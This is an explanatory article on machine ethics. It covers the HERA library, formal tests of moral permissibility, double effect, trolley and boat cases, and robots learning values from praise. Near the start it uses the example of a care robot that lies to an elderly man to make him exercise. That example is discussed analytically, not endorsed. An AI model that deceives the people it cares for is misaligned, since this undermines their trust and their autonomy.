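# Hybrid ethical reasoning in robots that explain and discuss their moral decisions

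## What a hybrid ethical reasoning robot is

A hybrid ethical reasoning robot judges whether an action is morally permissible, gives reasons for the judgment and can discuss it with a person. It is called hybrid because its reasoning either includes several ethical theories or combines explicit moral rules with components that learn from data. Research on such robots belongs to machine ethics. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish this field, which concerns what machines themselves do, from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. The best documented example of a hybrid system is HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library from 2017 whose designers demonstrated it on a talking robot head, Immanuel.

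Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* describes an everyday case for such a robot. A care robot in the home of the elderly Mr. Smith has the task of getting him to exercise and eat healthy food. He is unwilling, so the robot lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. Mr. Smith does his exercises because of the lie.

To decide whether it may tell the lie, and to answer for the decision afterwards, the robot needs:

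- a model of the situation, covering what it can do, what would follow (a false belief, exercise, better health) and what it is trying to achieve
- a test of permissibility, where "permissible" means only that a given ethical principle allows the action in that situation, and not that the principle requires it or ranks it best
- a way to settle conflicts, since Mr. Smith's health counts in favour of the lie and honesty counts against it
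- reasons it can state, taken from the facts that decided the matter
- a way to talk, so that Mr. Smith or his nurse can question the judgment.

Benzmueller and Lomfeld (2020) argue that people would have little reason to trust a machine that behaved well but could not explain or discuss its decisions. The decision processes of most modern learned systems are hidden, so in their view political demands for transparency are not enough, and the machines themselves should learn to give and take reasons for what they do.

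### What kind of moral agent it is

Many care robots do not need explicit moral reasoning. According to Yale Scientific, for example, the designers of a robot with limited autonomy can foresee that a patient may refuse medication, and can program the robot's response. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls this "operational morality". He reserves "functional morality" for machines that have to assess moral problems themselves because their designers could not predict every situation.

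In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor drew finer distinctions, which the field still uses, between four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like the device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will; Moor's main example is a normal adult human. He allows that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

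A robot that applies general principles to Mr. Smith's case, and would apply the same principles to a different case, is an explicit agent. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) think it is clearly better to build implicit agents where possible, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine and give assurances about its behaviour. Explicit reasoning becomes the only option when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for engineers to do this, as a private home with an uncooperative patient plausibly is.

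Does an explicit agent also have to be a full one? Moor argues that it does not, and his main comparison is chess. A chess program has no consciousness, yet it plays chess, because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. He treats free will in a similar way. People usually think that moral action requires it because humans have to overcome temptation and self-interest, and a designer need not give a robot either of these. Moor regards a different objection as the most serious: computers lack common-sense knowledge, on which ethics depends heavily. His answer is to limit the ambition, since a robot might do well enough in a narrow set of situations. (He was writing in 2007, and machines have since acquired a good deal of what he thought they lacked.)

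Allen and colleagues reach a similar position from an engineering perspective. They disagree about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but think the question can wait because the present task is to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. They observe that a system that causes harm unknowingly may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that this does little to protect the people it harms.

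Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, disputes Moor's scale and argues that its "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If that is right, the robot in Mr. Smith's home needs a different label, but its designers still have to decide whether it may lie to him.

A second dispute, over whether the ability to justify its choices makes a robot a full moral agent, matters more for robots that explain themselves. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield applied Moor's scheme to a robot from his own research that simulates the consequences of each available action and then chooses by harm-minimising rules. Winfield classes it as an explicit agent and calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot justify its choices afterwards. He treats that ability as a mark of full agency, which he separates from explicit agency by a huge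 gulf. Moor instead distinguishes full agents by their consciousness and free will, which explicit agents may lack, and he would test an explicit robot by asking it for justifications. Because ethical standards are fuzzy and people disagree about cases, comparing a robot's verdicts with human verdicts reveals little about its competence, and the quality of its reasons is better evidence. On Moor's reading, then, a robot can justify a decision without being a full moral agent. One weakness of his test is that a persuasive justification need not cite what actually produced the decision.

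Moor also distinguishes a robot's competence to make a decision from its authority to make it. A robot might be fully competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would still be justified in wanting to choose for herself. Mr. Smith would likewise be justified in wanting to make his own decisions about his exercises.

People routinely explain complex programs by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. Moor calls this "the intentional stance", a term he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The user of a word processor might say that it "believes" a word is misspelt, which predicts what the program will do without implying that it has an inner life. Statements about what a robot intends need not imply an inner life either. In HERA, an intention is an entry in the description of the situation.

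### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

A designer who has decided to build an explicit agent then has to choose where its ethics will come from. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach set out the usual options in *Artificial morality* (2005), and Wallach and Allen developed them in their book *Moral Machines* (2009).

In a top-down design, an ethical theory or a set of rules determines how the machine evaluates its options. The popular example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov's stories show how these laws fail, for instance when two people give a robot conflicting orders. A single overriding principle avoids that conflict but has other problems. To find the action with the best results, a computer would need extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology,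 and Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, expects the computational load to be tremendous. Allen and colleagues go further and call some key principles intractable, because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless.

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, adds two objections to top-down design. The first is that neither philosophers nor the public agree on which moral principles are correct, so any choice of one theory will be contested. The second is the frame problem, the difficulty of sorting relevant from irrelevant information when any new fact might change the verdict. Misselhorn does not think the frame problem defeats top-down design, because general principles can still capture part of morality.

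In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to behave instead of following explicit rules. It either tries out courses of action and learns from the rewards it receives for praiseworthy ones, or extracts patterns from examples. Wallach objected in 2007 that learning and simulated evolution were very slow and that nobody could say what goal a morally evolving machine should have. The objection about speed is weaker now. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, report that developers have more recently started switching to fully bottom-up methods, which infer moral preferences from human behaviour.

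Misselhorn's criticism of bottom-up systems applies regardless of speed. A purely learned system has no component that embodies its moral capacities, so engineers have nothing to inspect. Its behaviour is hard to predict, which puts users at risk, and its decisions are hard to reconstruct. She would confine such systems to strictly controlled laboratory conditions. In current practice they are used outside the laboratory, but the difficulty of reconstructing their decisions remains a serious problem for a robot that has to explain itself to Mr. Smith.

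Hybrid designs try to combine the inspectability of top-down approaches with the flexibility of bottom-up ones. Wallach and Allen's example, in the chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), is virtue, which a designer can describe explicitly but a machine might acquire through experience, as people do. Misselhorn gives a more practical example, in which a robot must decide how often and how insistently to intervene when a person in care has stopped moving about. Someone afraid of falling may welcome the interruption, while someone who prizes independence may resent it. Misselhorn proposes to set in advance which values matter in care, such as autonomy, health and privacy, and let the robot learn from each user how to weigh them. In 2019 this system was planned but not yet working.

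Some systems are hard to classify as top-down or bottom-up. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis asks where to put a system whose designers write the reward function by hand and then let the machine learn how to maximise it, since its goal is set top-down but its behaviour is learned bottom-up. Dennis also distinguishes systems that treat every decision as an ethical one from systems that keep ethics in a subsystem which constrains the rest, a distinction that cuts across the other categories.

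### Two senses of "hybrid"

Wallach, Allen and Misselhorn use "hybrid" for a system that combines explicit rules or values with learning. Other writers use it for a system that combines several ethical theories. *A hybrid bottom-up and top-down approach to machine medical ethics* (van Rysewyk, 2015) uses the first sense in its title but opens with the second, noting that the weaknesses of individual theories have led some philosophers to consider combining them.

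The two properties are independent. A robot could consult five theories without learning at all, or follow a single fixed rule and learn the rest of its behavior. GRACE, a recent design from *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), combines rules with learning. One module reasons explicitly about which types of action are permitted, a second picks the most effective action within those limits, and a guard lets only permissible actions through. In Dennis's terms, its ethics is in a constraining subsystem.

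HERA is hybrid because it includes several ethical theories. Only a small part of it is learned. In one extension, the robot starts uncertain about what people value and revises its estimates when it sees them praise or sanction an outcome. People write the rest by hand, including the principles and the description of each situation. This makes HERA close to a pure top-down design in Wallach and Allen's scheme, with the problems of such designs. Including several theories partly answers the objection that nobody agrees on one, but people must still decide which facts belong in each description. Lindner and colleagues list the need to engineer these descriptions as a limitation.

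### The origin of HERA and Immanuel

Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel of the University of Freiburg developed HERA with Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark. They were responding to the worry that a robot that only optimises may cause considerable harm on the way to the best final result, and they wanted logically sound tools that engineers could put into real robots. In their view, most existing systems either labelled specific actions as forbidden or stuck to utilitarian optimisation. They gave three reasons for giving a robot several ethical views instead. First, a plan that passes several principles might be acceptable to more people. Second, when the principles disagree, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask humans what they think is right. Third, designers can give robots different personalities by giving them different moral views. They used Immanuel,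 whose name is a loose acronym for "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes", to study how much people's moral reasoning varies when they deal with a robot, and to test the claim that such machines need multiple theories and not just "the right one".

These reasons differ in strength. The one about acceptability is an empirical guess and is worded as one. The one about personalities is a convenience for designers, and someone who thinks that moral questions have correct answers may find it unsettling. The case for hesitating and asking is the strongest, because it lets the robot act on disagreement between theories. It also makes conversation part of the design. *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen) presents Immanuel as a conversational robot that can defend more than one view of a delicate situation.

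### The ethical theories in plain words

Under utilitarianism, an action is permissible if no available alternative would produce more overall good. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. One death is better than five, so a utilitarian would throw the switch. Only the results matter, not the bystander's intentions or the means used.

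Under deontology, whether an action is permissible depends on duties, so an action can be forbidden no matter how much good it would do. In the best known version, Immanuel Kant's, nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, a set of teaching slides on HERA, gives an example. Bob gives Alice flowers so that Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. The gift is impermissible by Kant's test, even though everyone enjoys it, because Alice's happiness is not part of Bob's goal and he is only using her to please Celia.

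The principle of double effect stands between the two. It lets an agent accept a bad effect as the side effect of a good act if the good is weighty enough, but the agent may never intend the bad effect or use it as a means. The principle permits throwing the switch, since the death on the side track does nothing to save the five. If the only way to stop the trolley is instead to push a large man off a bridge into its path, a utilitarian calculation comes out the same, because the numbers are the same. Double effect forbids the push, because the harm to the man is what saves the others. Most people's intuitions match the principle, as Wallach reports that most would throw the switch and only a small percentage would push.

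The 2017 version of HERA included utilitarianism, double effect, a rule against doing any harm, and a "Pareto" principle, which rules out an option only when another is better in some respect and worse in none. The Edinburgh slides also list several deontological principles, including Kant's.

It is an open question whether a robot should reason with philosophers' theories at all. Dennis points out that ordinary people do not use these theories much and still function as moral agents, and she suggests that the concept of responsibilities might serve robots better. Lindner and colleagues also found that human moral reasoning goes well beyond the choice between utilitarianism and deontology, which they took as a reason to model more standpoints.

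## Judging an action under several ethical principles

In HERA, a person describes the situation once, in a causal agency model, and separately writes each ethical principle as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then computes whether the formula is true when the robot performs a given action. If it is, the action is permissible under that principle. Every principle is applied to the same model, so when two principles lead to different judgments of an action, the difference doesn't come from the facts.

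### The causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues define a causal agency model as a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W). It is a variant of Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern's causal networks in which every variable is either true or false.

- A is the set of actions. Refraining from action has a variable of its own.
- C is the set of possible consequences.
- F is a set of equations, one for each consequence, giving the conditions under which it occurs. For example, c := a means that c occurs exactly when the agent does a. The equations can form chains but not loops.
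- I lists what the agent intends by each action. This always includes the action itself, and may include consequences that the action influences.
- u assigns a whole number to each action and consequence: positive for good, negative for bad, zero for neutral. A consequence's failure to occur can have a value too, and the value of several facts together is their sum.
- W is the set of options. In each option exactly one action is true.

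Once the agent has picked an option, the equations determine everything else. The program first computes the consequences that depend only on actions, then the ones that depend on those consequences, and so on.

Some principles also need to know what an action causes. HERA uses the but-for test, which is common in law: y caused φ if φ would not have happened but for y. Formally, y is a but-for cause of φ (written y ⇝ φ) in option w of model M if

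M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M[¬y], w ⊨ ¬φ

where ⊨ means "makes true". The left-hand part requires that y and φ both actually hold. The right-hand part concerns an altered model, M[¬y], in which the program sets y to false, ignores the equation that normally determines y, and recomputes everything that depends on it. If φ is now false, y was necessary for it.

The variable for refraining never appears in an equation, so changing it never changes any other variable. In HERA, refraining therefore causes nothing, whatever happens afterwards. This is how HERA distinguishes causing harm from letting it happen, and a strict consequentialist would not accept it as a neutral modelling choice.

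### The principles as formulas

Below, a is the action under judgment and w is the option in which the agent performs it.

- Utilitarian principle: u(w) ≥ u(w′) for every available option w′, where u(w) is the total value of the consequences that do and do not occur in w. No alternative may have a higher total.
- Pareto principle: no option w′ dominates w. In set notation, w′ dominates w if good(w) ⊆ good(w′) and bad(w′) ⊆ bad(w), and at least one of the two pairs of sets differs. Switching to w′ would then lose nothing good, add nothing bad and improve something.
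- Deontological principle: ¬Bad(a), that is, u(a) ≥ 0. The act must not be bad in itself.
- Do-no-harm principle: Bad(c) → ¬(a ⇝ c) for every consequence c. The act may not cause anything bad.

Lindner and Möllney give the deontological and do-no-harm formulas in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*. The deontological formula is very simple, since it depends only on a number that the modeller has entered. The basic models do not represent people, so they cannot express Kant's rule against using people merely as means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds people to the models and records whether each consequence affects a person for better or for worse.

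The principle of double effect has five conditions, and an action must meet all of them:

1. u(a) ≥ 0. The act is good or neutral in itself.
2. u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. u(c) > 0 for some intended c. The agent intends something good.
4. There are no c and c′ such that c ⇝ c′, u(c) < 0 and u(c′) > 0. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. u(cons(a)) > 0, where cons(a) contains the facts that the act causes. The good outweighs the bad.

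As worded, the last condition requires "proportionally grave reasons" for accepting the harm. The formula is weaker because it only requires a total above zero, and the action need not be the best one available.

### The runaway trolley

In the trolley case, a₁ is throwing the switch and a₂ is refraining. The consequences are c₁, the death of the one person on the side track, and c₂, the death of the five. The rest of the model is:

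- equations: c₁ := a₁ and c₂ := ¬a₁
- values: u(c₁) = −1, u(c₂) = −5, u(¬c₁) = +1, u(¬c₂) = +5, with both actions at 0
- intentions: I(a₁) = {a₁, ¬c₂}, since the bystander throws the switch to save the five.

If the bystander throws the switch, c₁ is true and c₂ is false, for a total of −1 + 5 = +4. If the bystander refrains, the total is +1 − 5 = −4. Four of the principles then give these verdicts:

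| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permissible | forbidden | +4 is higher than −4 |
| Pareto | permissible | permissible | each option spares someone who dies in the other, so neither dominates |
| Deontological | permissible | permissible | both acts have the value 0 |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | permissible | throwing the switch causes c₁, while refraining causes nothing |

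Double effect permits throwing the switch. The act is neutral, and the bystander intends the survival of the five, which is good, and nothing bad. To check the condition on means, the program sets c₁ to false while leaving the switch thrown. Since c₂ depends only on the switch, the five still survive, so the one person's death is not a means of saving them. The act causes c₁ and ¬c₂, which together are worth +4. (The published definition counts only variables as consequences and not their negations. Read that strictly, it would leave out the survival of the five and forbid the act, but the worked examples count negations too.)

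The paper is inconsistent about whether double effect permits refraining. Its results table marks refraining "N/A" under double effect, on the grounds that refraining has no direct consequences for the principle to assess. The paper later says that double effect permits refraining in the trolley case, because the deaths are not part of the agent's plan. Neither answer follows from the formula. Refraining causes nothing, so its total is 0, and the last condition requires more than 0. A program that applied the definition literally would therefore forbid refraining, and whenever double effect also forbade acting, the robot would have no permissible option.

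Lindner and colleagues give an empirical reason for keeping both the utilitarian and the Pareto principles. In a psychological study by members of the same group, the two principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. The principles disagree about refraining from action in the trolley case.

### The overloaded boat

An overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die but the other three will live. Otherwise, all four will drown.

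Here a₁ is throwing the man overboard and a₂ is refraining. The consequences are c₁ (the ship sinks), c₂ (the big man dies) and c₃ (the other three die), with these equations:

- c₁ := ¬a₁
- c₂ := a₁ ∨ c₁, so the man dies if the crew throw him overboard or if the ship sinks
- c₃ := c₁

The man's death has a value of −1 and the deaths of the other three a value of −3, while their survival is valued at +1 and +3 respectively. The crew intend to save the three. Throwing the man overboard totals −1 + 3 = +2, and refraining totals −1 − 3 = −4, so the utilitarian principle requires throwing him. The Pareto principle gives the same result in this case because the man dies either way, so throwing him overboard makes nothing worse and saves three people.

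Double effect also permits the throw, even though the principle is best known for forbidding people to push a man off a bridge. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the throw seems to break the condition on means. They reply that it is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because if the program sets a₁ to false, the ship sinks and he drowns anyway.

That calculation is correct, but the condition on means concerns whether the man's death causes the others to survive, and in this model it does not. If the program sets c₂ to false and leaves a₁ true, the ship still floats and the three still live. Double effect would therefore permit the throw even if HERA counted it as the cause of the man's death. The total in the last condition would only fall from +3 to +2.

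The but-for test affects what the do-no-harm principle permits. The paper gives no do-no-harm verdict for the boat case, but one follows from the formula. The man's drowning is the only bad consequence of throwing him into the sea, and by the but-for test the throw does not cause it. The principle therefore permits the crew to throw him overboard.

The but-for test is known to fail in cases of pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced, and overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, and cite the 2017 paper on HERA among the works that rely on the test. In one of their examples, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake, and either discharge alone would be enough to leave a village without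 drinking water. The village would still have lost its water if only one factory had discharged, so by the but-for test neither factory caused the harm. If a robot ran each factory under the do-no-harm principle, the principle would permit both discharges.

Two other definitions of causation avoid this problem. Halpern's later definition, which *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) summarises, keeps the but-for test but allows some other variables to be held at their actual values. In the boat example, the ship actually stays afloat. If c₁ (the sinking) is kept false while a₁ (the throw) is made false, the man lives, so the throw counts as a cause of his death. Sarmiento and colleagues object that such definitions rely on situations the model rules out, in this case an overloaded ship that does not sink. They prefer the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary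 element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. The throw also passes this test, because it was enough to kill the man and the ship never sank.

Lindner and colleagues knew of Halpern's more elaborate definitions of causation but considered them irrelevant for their purposes. They were right about double effect, since neither repair changes the verdict in the boat case, but that case is good evidence against using the but-for test in a do-no-harm rule.

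The double-effect verdict depends on how the case is modelled. The three are saved because the man is no longer in the boat, but the model has no variable for this. Suppose a modeller adds c₄ (the man is in the sea), with c₄ := a₁ and c₁ := ¬c₄. Double effect still permits the throw if c₄ has the value 0, but forbids it if the value is −1, because something bad is then a means of saving the others. Before applying any principle, the modeller therefore has to make a moral judgement about whether being thrown into the sea is bad, apart from dying there. The original verdict is not absurd, since the man loses only the short time until the boat would have sunk, but its proof depends on that judgement.

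### How far the verdict depends on the modeller

The deontological verdict on the trolley problem is even easier to change. Lindner and Möllney note that deontology forbids pulling the lever according to many textbooks, but permits it in their model. If the act itself is given a negative value, the model forbids it too. They consider this justified if the modeller believes that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing. The same change makes the principle of double effect forbid the act, because the principle's first condition fails.

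Less obvious modelling choices can also change a verdict. In the trolley case, a modeller might reasonably give survival no value and count only deaths, so that throwing the switch totals −1 and not throwing it totals −5. The utilitarian verdict would stay the same, but double effect would forbid throwing the switch, because the bystander would no longer intend anything of positive value.

Causal claims also depend on the model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that A may be a cause of B in one causal model and not in another. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two shortcuts in other machine-ethics systems that lead to poor judgments. Some systems make the death a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which makes the act equivalent to shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to it. If a hitman shot one of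 the people on the track before the trolley turned, such a system would attribute that death to the bystander. HERA, which Sarmiento and colleagues count among the few exceptions, avoids both shortcuts by representing the causal steps explicitly.

A mistake in a model can also be hard to spot. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. It ran on Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and used double effect. The model contained this chain:

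- turning on the lights makes the lights be on
- people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight
- people leave the house if the system attempts an evacuation and they can see
- people are safe if they leave.

Safety had the value +10, and having the lights on had the value −1 because it uses electricity. The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate. Instead, the −1 made "lights on" a bad consequence, and since people needed light to get out, it was also a means to their safety, which double effect forbids regardless of the size of the benefit. (The published model also lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights, so it breaks the condition against intending anything bad as well.)

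The developers of Juno could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. Nobody's escape depends on that consequence, so the use of electricity would no longer count as a means.

Dennis and Fisher think the smart home example shows that people without training in logic could easily approve a model without noticing what follows from it. They therefore reject the hope of some researchers that a system can be made correct by construction by having the people it affects approve its values in advance. They recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the house evacuates its occupants in every fire, day or night. That check would have exposed the error, but checking scenarios only works where people already agree on the right answer.

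### From single actions to plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each action separately can give the wrong result. A utilitarian robot that did so could never accept a small loss now for a large gain later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore extends the method to whole plans.

A standard planning task consists of variables describing the world, actions with preconditions and effects, an initial state and a goal. The model adds events that happen on their own at set times, and assigns values to actions and facts. In the trolley case, the bystander can pull the lever at time 0. The trolley moves onto one of the tracks at time 1 and kills whoever is there at time 2. The goal plays the role that intentions play in HERA, and the value of a plan is the total value of the facts in its final state.

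A plan is permissible under each principle if it meets the following test:

- Deontological: no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- Utilitarian: no reachable state has a higher value than the plan's final state.
- Do-no-harm: every harm in the final state would still be there after the removal of any subset of the plan's actions.
- Asimovian (after Asimov's first law): no other plan would avoid any harm in the final state.
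- Do-no-instrumental-harm: no harm is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some subset of the actions would make part of the goal fail.
- Double effect: the plan passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a positive value.

The Asimovian test is the strictest about harm. No plan passes it in either the trolley or the footbridge case, because whatever the agent does, someone dies whom another plan would have saved.

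Double effect permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man off the footbridge. The push fails because the modellers gave it the value −1 and because the man's death is a means of saving the five. The second reason depends on how the model represents his death. A single fact, "dead on track", covers both the man's death and his position, so deleting it puts him back on the bridge and the trolley kills the five. If the model had separate facts for "on the track" and "dead", deleting the death would leave his body in the trolley's path, and his death would no longer count as a means. The boat model keeps the man's death separate from what saves the others, which partly explains why double effect treats the boat and footbridge cases so differently.

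The tests consider subsets of actions because removing one action at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a plan includes both switching on a lamp and lighting a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if either action is removed, so only removing both shows that the light was needed. Always removing every occurrence of an action can also miss a cause. If a plan includes pressing a toggle switch twice, removing both presses does not change the lamp's final state, but removing one does.

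This partly repairs the but-for test. If a robot's plan contains two actions that would each cause the same harm, removing both shows that the plan causes the harm, so the plan fails the do-no-harm test. The repair does not help when something outside the plan would have caused the harm anyway, as with the sinking boat or the other factory.

Considering subsets takes a lot of computation. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 subsets, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Lindner and colleagues proved how hard it is to check a given plan in the worst case:

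| Principle | Complexity of checking a plan |
|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time (linear in the length of the plan) |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

In a co-NP-complete problem, a violation, such as a subset of actions whose removal prevents the harm, is easy to confirm once found. Showing that none exists may require searching exponentially many subsets, and no known method always avoids this. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but computer scientists believe they are even harder.

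The proof for utilitarianism shows that checking whether a plan is permissible is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. It adds two facts, g₁ and g₂, each worth 1, to an arbitrary planning problem. The robot can always bring about g₁, but can bring about g₂ only after solving the original problem. A plan that achieves only g₁ is therefore optimal exactly when the original problem has no solution. This supports the older worry that utilitarianism requires too much computation, without assuming that an action's consequences are endless, since every model here is finite.

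*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), a survey of such complexity results, concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results on plans support a more modest conclusion because they describe the worst case, and a household robot with a short plan and a small model could often complete the checks. They also assume a correct model, and the smart home failed even though its model was small enough to check by hand.

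### Another formalisation of double effect

HERA's version of double effect is one of several. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) uses a richer logic that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a particular time. Its conditions are broadly the same as HERA's, but it defines several of them differently.

They require the net benefit to exceed a threshold γ, whereas HERA requires only that it exceed zero. This is closer to the traditional idea that the good must be weighty enough, although someone still has to choose γ. Their formula also counts removing something bad as a good effect, so it can work with a scale that assigns values only to deaths. They propose a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but leave it out of the formal version because the reasoning it requires is too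 hard to compute.

The biggest difference is how they define a means. HERA removes the bad fact and checks whether the good one still holds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove everything in the model about the people and objects involved in the bad fact. In the footbridge case this removes the man, so nothing stops the trolley and his death counts as a means, even though their model has separate facts for his position and his death. Their test is therefore less sensitive to the wording of the model in this case. But it can also mistake a side effect for a means. If a rescuer sprains an ankle while pulling people out of the water, removing the rescuer also removes the rescue, so the sprain would count as a means. They call their definition "far from perfect".

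The formalisation was tested on a switch case and a footbridge case. In each, two people were in danger and saving them would kill a third. With γ at 0.5, the program permitted the switch but rejected the push, which failed only the condition on means. Each check took about half a second or less. These two small cases show that a computer can apply the definition, but not how well it would work in a household.

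They also sketch a version for planning systems, in which an effect is a means to a later one if it is a precondition of an earlier action in the plan. Lindner and colleagues object that this definition ignores that different actions may serve different parts of the goal and that a combination of actions can be a cause. The definition also treats coming earlier as the same as being necessary.

In HERA, a person enters the agent's intentions by hand. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations, the program infers that the agent intends to save the two people because the agent believes that it ought to, though a person still has to enter the obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that intentions cannot be inferred from values alone, because an agent that knows it cannot win a million dollars may strongly value winning the money without intending to win it.

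Intentions can also change the verdict when everything else is equal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Double effect forbids that car's action and permits the other's. To apply the principle to an existing system, an engineer therefore needs access to the system's intentions and the prohibitions it works under. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify compliance when only a system's inputs and outputs are available, because an engineer who asked the system about its intentions would have to trust its answer.

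## Learning values and principles from people

In the examples so far, a person entered every value by hand. A robot can also learn some of this from people. In an extension of HERA, it learns whether an outcome is good or bad from what people praise and sanction. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that learns from ethicists which duty should prevail when duties conflict. The care system that Misselhorn proposed would learn how one particular user weighs the values at stake. (Other designs learn rules from a moral advisor who corrects the robot, or use models trained on large amounts of text.)

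### Learning from praise

A robot that is unsure what people value can't rely on a single causal agency model, because each model assigns definite values. Lindner and colleagues therefore use a doxastic (belief-related) causal agency model, which is a pair (B, π), where B is a set of causal agency models and π is a probability distribution over them. The probability of each model is the robot's degree of belief that that model's values are correct.

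One example is "cake or death", a problem that Stuart Armstrong devised. A robot can either bake a cake or kill three people. It knows the size of each outcome's value, 1 for the cake and 3 for the deaths, but not whether each value is positive (good) or negative (bad). That gives four models, which the robot at first considers equally likely.

The robot then observes people. The probability of seeing someone praise an outcome is 0.8 if the outcome is good and 0.2 otherwise. The probability of seeing a sanction, meaning an expression of disapproval, is 0.8 if the outcome is bad and 0.2 otherwise. After each observation, the robot multiplies its belief in each model by the relevant probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

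Suppose someone praises a cake. The two models in which cake is good get 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 each, and the other two get 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 each. These add up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles them. The robot then sees someone sanction a death and updates again:

| Model | Cake | Three deaths | At first | After the praise | After the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
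| M₂ | +1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| M₃ | −1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| M₄ | +1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot still needs an ethical principle to get from values to permissibility. Its belief that an act is permissible under a principle is the total probability of the models in which the principle permits the act. After both observations, the results are:

| Principle | Baking | Killing |
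|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | M₁ + M₂ = 0.80 | M₃ + M₄ = 0.20 |
| Double effect | M₂ + M₄ = 0.80 | M₃ + M₄ = 0.20 |
| Pareto | M₁ + M₂ + M₄ = 0.96 | M₁ + M₃ + M₄ = 0.36 |

The robot ends with the same beliefs under the utilitarian principle and double effect, but reaches them differently. Because the deaths matter more than the cake, the utilitarian verdict depends only on whether deaths are good or bad. A utilitarian robot therefore learns nothing about what it may do from praise for a cake, and both of its beliefs stay at 0.50 until it sees the sanction. Under double effect, the praise alone raises the belief that baking is permissible to 0.80, because permissibility depends on whether the act brings about something good, not on whether another act would be better. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find the praise less informative.

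The Pareto principle still gives killing a 0.36 probability of being permissible because it ignores how good or bad outcomes are and forbids an act only when another option dominates it. In M₁ both outcomes are bad, and killing avoids the bad of the cake, so baking does not dominate it. In M₄ both are good, and killing brings about a good that baking doesn't. Baking dominates killing only in M₂, where cake is good and deaths are bad. M₂ has a probability of 0.64, which leaves 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Even if the robot saw more sanctions against killing and became nearly certain that deaths are bad, its belief that cake is good would stay at 0.80, so its belief that killing is permissible could never fall below 0.20.

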